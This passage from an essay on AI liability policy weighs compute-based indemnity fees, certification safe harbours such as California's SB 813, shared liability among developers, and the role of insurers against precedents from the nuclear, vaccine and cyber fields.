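A bigger weakness is that the fee would do little to encourage care. Trout criticises the old government fees for nuclear indemnity because they depended on a plant's maximum power, and so rewarded operators only for building smaller plants. A fee based on compute has much the same fault. The paper's sample survey question is about "an AI trained on compute x", so a developer that tests for months would pay as much as one that skips testing. The fee would affect activity by discouraging large training runs, but it would reward care only if the whole industry became safer and the experts noticed. The survey could ask about each developer's precautions instead, but outside experts would then need the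 confidential information that the survey was meant to make unnecessary.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, reject a tax on AI risk because they think nobody can measure the risk in advance. They prefer liability, which adjusts to the harm that occurs. But liability fails when a disaster bankrupts the developer. Weil has proposed elsewhere that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that point to a risk of something far worse. Trout replies that courts would estimate that risk erratically, that the awards might be unconstitutional, and that developers might respond by hiring better lawyers. The tax and the punitive damages both require someone to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A panel of experts will probably estimate it better than a jury, though the jury has the advantage of knowing what the defendant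 did.

The scheme's most direct support for safety may be its research fund. Developers would choose safety projects to support, and the government would add money from the fees under a formula called quadratic financing. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets $16 million, but if one developer gives $4 million, it gets only that $4 million. The formula favours work that several companies want and none would pay for alone.

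### Certificates that block lawsuits

Ball proposes that a government commission license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers that volunteer. A certified developer could not be sued for harm that someone else caused by misusing its model. It would lose that protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its certifier withdrew the certificate. The protection would not cover accidents in a developer's own testing, so OpenAI would still have been liable for the break-in at Hugging Face. It also would not clearly cover the triage tool, since the hospital used it as intended.

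His main argument is that AI will be at least as general a tool as the telephone, and nobody can sue a telephone company because a swindler used the phone. He adds that courts ask whether a harm was foreseeable, and almost any human act is a foreseeable use of intelligence. Lawyers would also sue the richest company involved, however small its part.

The analogy is weakest on who can prevent the harm. A telephone company can do little about what callers say, whereas an AI developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for attempts to get round the refusals. Ball lists both among the tasks for which only the developer could take primary responsibility. Certification might make developers do them, but that would depend on the certifier. Ball also complains that only about half the money in American injury suits reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the vaccine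 programme. His own plan has no fund, so a victim whose attacker is penniless or unknown would get nothing.

Weil and Arnold object that such safe harbours greatly reduce the incentive to take precautions the standard does not expressly require. For example, a developer might run the compulsory tests but drop the monitoring.

Competition among certifiers could weaken the standards. Ball wants several certifiers to compete on cost and method, but developers would choose and pay them, and might well prefer the most lenient. According to CSIS, Weil compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers shopped around for a good rating. CSIS answers that certifiers would need a public licence and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio forbid their staff to own shares in the firms they verify. Those rules address bribery more than the certifiers' need to keep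 customers. Ball also proposes a stronger safeguard: the government could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. That gives developers a reason to avoid disreputable certifiers, but it also makes the penalty hard to use, because revoking one licence could expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once.

### What happened to California's SB 813

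California considered a broader version of this bargain but enacted only the verification part. As introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, SB 813 would have given developers a defence to any claim for injury or property damage if a private body had certified the model, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The defence was not limited to harm from users' misuse, so the patient in the triage case would have lost her claim against the developer if its model had been certified.

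The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of that version, warned that immunity discourages careful planning. It also found the checks on certifiers weak, since applicants would audit their own independence from the industry and the attorney general could not amend their plans. The bill's sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal, and Fathom paid for the CSIS report. Three of the most prominent cases for private certification therefore have the same backer, though this does not refute their arguments.

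Legislators first weakened the defence to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. They later removed that presumption. LegiScan's *Independent verification organizations* records final votes of 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate on 30 August 2026. The bill became law on 9 September, and the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists no protection from lawsuits. The law gives a state agency until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating the verifiers.

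Other states have kept a legal reward for verification. Connecticut will give a system's verification defined weight as evidence in court, in a pilot that starts in July 2027. A bill in Ohio would go much further. As CSIS describes it, a verified developer would get a presumption against liability that a victim could defeat only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, deceit or concealment, so a developer that was merely careless would usually win.

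### Developers that answer for one another

Friedman would leave the responsible developer's liability unchanged and require other leading developers to pay any damages it could not. If a developer with $50 billion caused $80 billion of damage, it would pay the full $50 billion and the others would share the remaining $30 billion. The proposal follows the American system of guaranty associations, in which insurers cover the policyholders of a failed competitor.

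In this strict form, the plan cannot make the developer less careful about damages, since the developer still loses everything before its rivals pay. The plan could make rivals demand better behaviour, because they would be paying for the developer's mistakes. They might agree on common audits, share safety tools or set up their own insurer. Friedman suggests that the law exempt this cooperation from antitrust rules.

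Each firm's share would depend on its riskiness, which improves on the equal shares that reactor owners pay. But the suggested measures of risk are compute, model size and AI revenue. As with the training fee, a developer could reduce its share by scaling down, but not by testing more.

Friedman also considers letting the shared layer start before the developer is bankrupt, for example if the firm were close to a major safety breakthrough, but every developer in trouble would claim to be close to one. He would limit the damage by treating rivals' payments as loans or cutting the firm off from government grants. Even so, requiring bankruptcy first seems much safer.

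AI developers might not police one another. Nuclear companies did so mainly because they feared that another accident would close every plant, and most of them weren't competing for the same customers. AI developers guard their methods closely, so they may refuse to let a rival's inspectors in. They may also use safety complaints to slow a rival down. The plan also does nothing unless a court first holds somebody liable, as Friedman acknowledges.

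### Insurers' retreat and a federal layer

Many American insurers are trying to stop covering AI. CSIS reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, and that more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. One insurer excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because the complaint mentions AI. Specialist policies exist, but most are capped at $25 million to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

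The two main difficulties for insurers are that they can't see how a customer uses AI and that one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurance normally works because customers' losses, such as those from fires, are unrelated to each other.

OpenAI's standard contract limits what it owes a business customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms, with an exception for copyright and similar claims. A hospital that wanted better terms would have only a few developers to choose from. If its insurer also excludes AI, the hospital bears the remaining loss, which gives a solvent hospital a stronger reason to check the tool or do without it. Insurers' exclusion of AI therefore threatens the spread of AI more clearly than it threatens safety, and CSIS is mostly worried about the spread.

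CSIS proposes starting with a national database of AI incidents, which insurers could use to set prices, and adding a federal backstop last. It cites a sketch by insurers and AI researchers in which private insurance would pay about the first $500 million of losses, an industry pool would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would pay anything above that. The order matters because it puts private money at risk before public money.

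The proposal may not keep enough of the responsible developer's money at risk. Suppose six developers share the pool equally and one of them causes a $20 billion disaster. Insurance pays $500 million and each developer pays $3.25 billion. A developer that could have paid the full $20 billion avoids most of the loss, so it has less incentive to prevent the disaster. Friedman's rule would make that developer pay the whole sum before anyone else contributed. The federal layer would reduce care less than the pool would, since few developers could pay such large amounts anyway.

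CSIS admits that the nuclear model needs heavy changes. There are about a hundred reactors, all in known places, whereas businesses have built the same few AI models into millions of tasks. Congress would have to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe, or lawyers would argue about it for years. A backstop may also be unnecessary. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a private insurance market to grow, as one did for cyberattacks, and call fears that AI harms can't be insured exaggerated.

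### Would insurers make AI developers safer?

Cover weakens a firm's own reason to take care, but it gives the insurer a reason to supervise the firm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* argues that this supervision can outweigh the lost incentive when the firm's incentives were poor to begin with. AI looks like a promising case because developers are racing each other, may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and share the benefits of safety research with competitors who paid nothing for it. An insurer covering all of them would gain from research that no single developer would fund.

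The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff draw the opposite lesson from cyber insurance. Cyber insurers competed on price, required little security and often paid the ransom, which may have encouraged more attacks. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that some insurers supplied lawyers who kept investigators' findings from the policyholder, in case they became evidence of negligence. Withholding the findings reduces claims without reducing the danger.

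Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved, and now scan customers' systems continuously and insist on basic protections. AI should be easier to test than a reactor, because an insurer can cheaply attack a live model and see what it does. Even crude premiums would restrain deployment, because they would rise with its scale. As evidence that rare disasters can be priced, Trout notes that in the 1970s insurers estimated about one serious nuclear incident per 400 reactor-years, far closer to later experience than a government estimate of one in 20,000. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because there have been so few accidents to compare the estimates with.

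Both sides doubt that an ordinary competitive insurance market would work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* recommends compulsory cover for catastrophes only, from a single specialised insurer that the developers preferably own together, and a ban on developers insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. The practical disagreement is therefore about whether legislators would create such an unusual arrangement, and whether the insurer would stay independent of its few very large members. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he finished the research before joining it.

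Weil and Arnold make a simpler point that applies to every version. If nobody expects a developer to owe damages, it has no reason to buy liability insurance, and insurers have no reason to inspect it. Requiring insurance doesn't help if the law has removed the claims it would cover. The CSIS plan relies on insurers to discipline AI firms but also praises Ohio's bill. These positions conflict, because if verified developers almost always won in court, their insurers would have little money at stake and little reason to check anything beyond the certificate.

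### Where the comparisons with other fields fail

The differences between AI and the older fields weaken the case for Tran's fund and Ball's certificates the most. Both would remove a reason for developers to be careful, and both would rely on institutions that AI mostly lacks.

Regulators license vaccines, reactors and rocket launches before anyone is exposed to them, but developers can release most AI systems without prior approval. According to CSIS, even EU legislators have postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A sandbox provides some of the missing oversight, because a regulator sees the plan and can stop the test. The vaccine precedent therefore fits Tran's fund tolerably well during a closely supervised trial, but badly once the product leaves the sandbox, when the fund would keep paying even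 though supervision might have ended.

A certificate's value depends on the standard behind it. Insurers could ask about a fuel tank's age and material because engineers knew why tanks leaked, but nobody has a comparable list of risk factors for AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes industry groups that called the present system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". The groups were opposing a bill, but the committee largely agreed that the framework was missing. Under Ball's plan, developers would get their protection while certifiers were still working out what to check.

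Developers also keep changing models after approval, almost weekly according to Ball, who would therefore regulate the company instead of each model. That is sensible, but a yearly audit could still miss a dangerous change for months. A fee charged at training could also miss later changes. Ball points out that many compute thresholds failed to cover the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from further training after the initial run.

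The lack of loss data is a bigger problem for the pricing schemes. CSIS would wait for the data before creating a backstop, while Trout would use expert judgement in the meantime. Waiting will produce useful data on frequent, modest harms but not on catastrophes, so any price for catastrophes will still depend on judgement.

No fund is large enough to cover the worst harms. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, a loss that would bankrupt all AI developers combined. Shared liability adds no deterrence for losses beyond what developers can jointly pay. A fee paid before training still adds deterrence, even if the disaster would leave no government able to honour the indemnity. This is the best argument for Trout's approach over the alternatives.

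But competition among developers could also make a fee ineffective. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who said he had held back on AI until he decided that it would happen with or without him. Suppose three more months of testing would cost a developer $600 million in profits, most of which would go to a rival that released first. The developer would lose the full $600 million, but society would lose much less because customers would buy the rival's model. Even if testing saved the developer the entire $100 million fee in the earlier example, the developer would still release at once. Requiring every developer to run the same tests before release would remove most of the advantage of skipping them, which a correctly priced indemnity cannot do.
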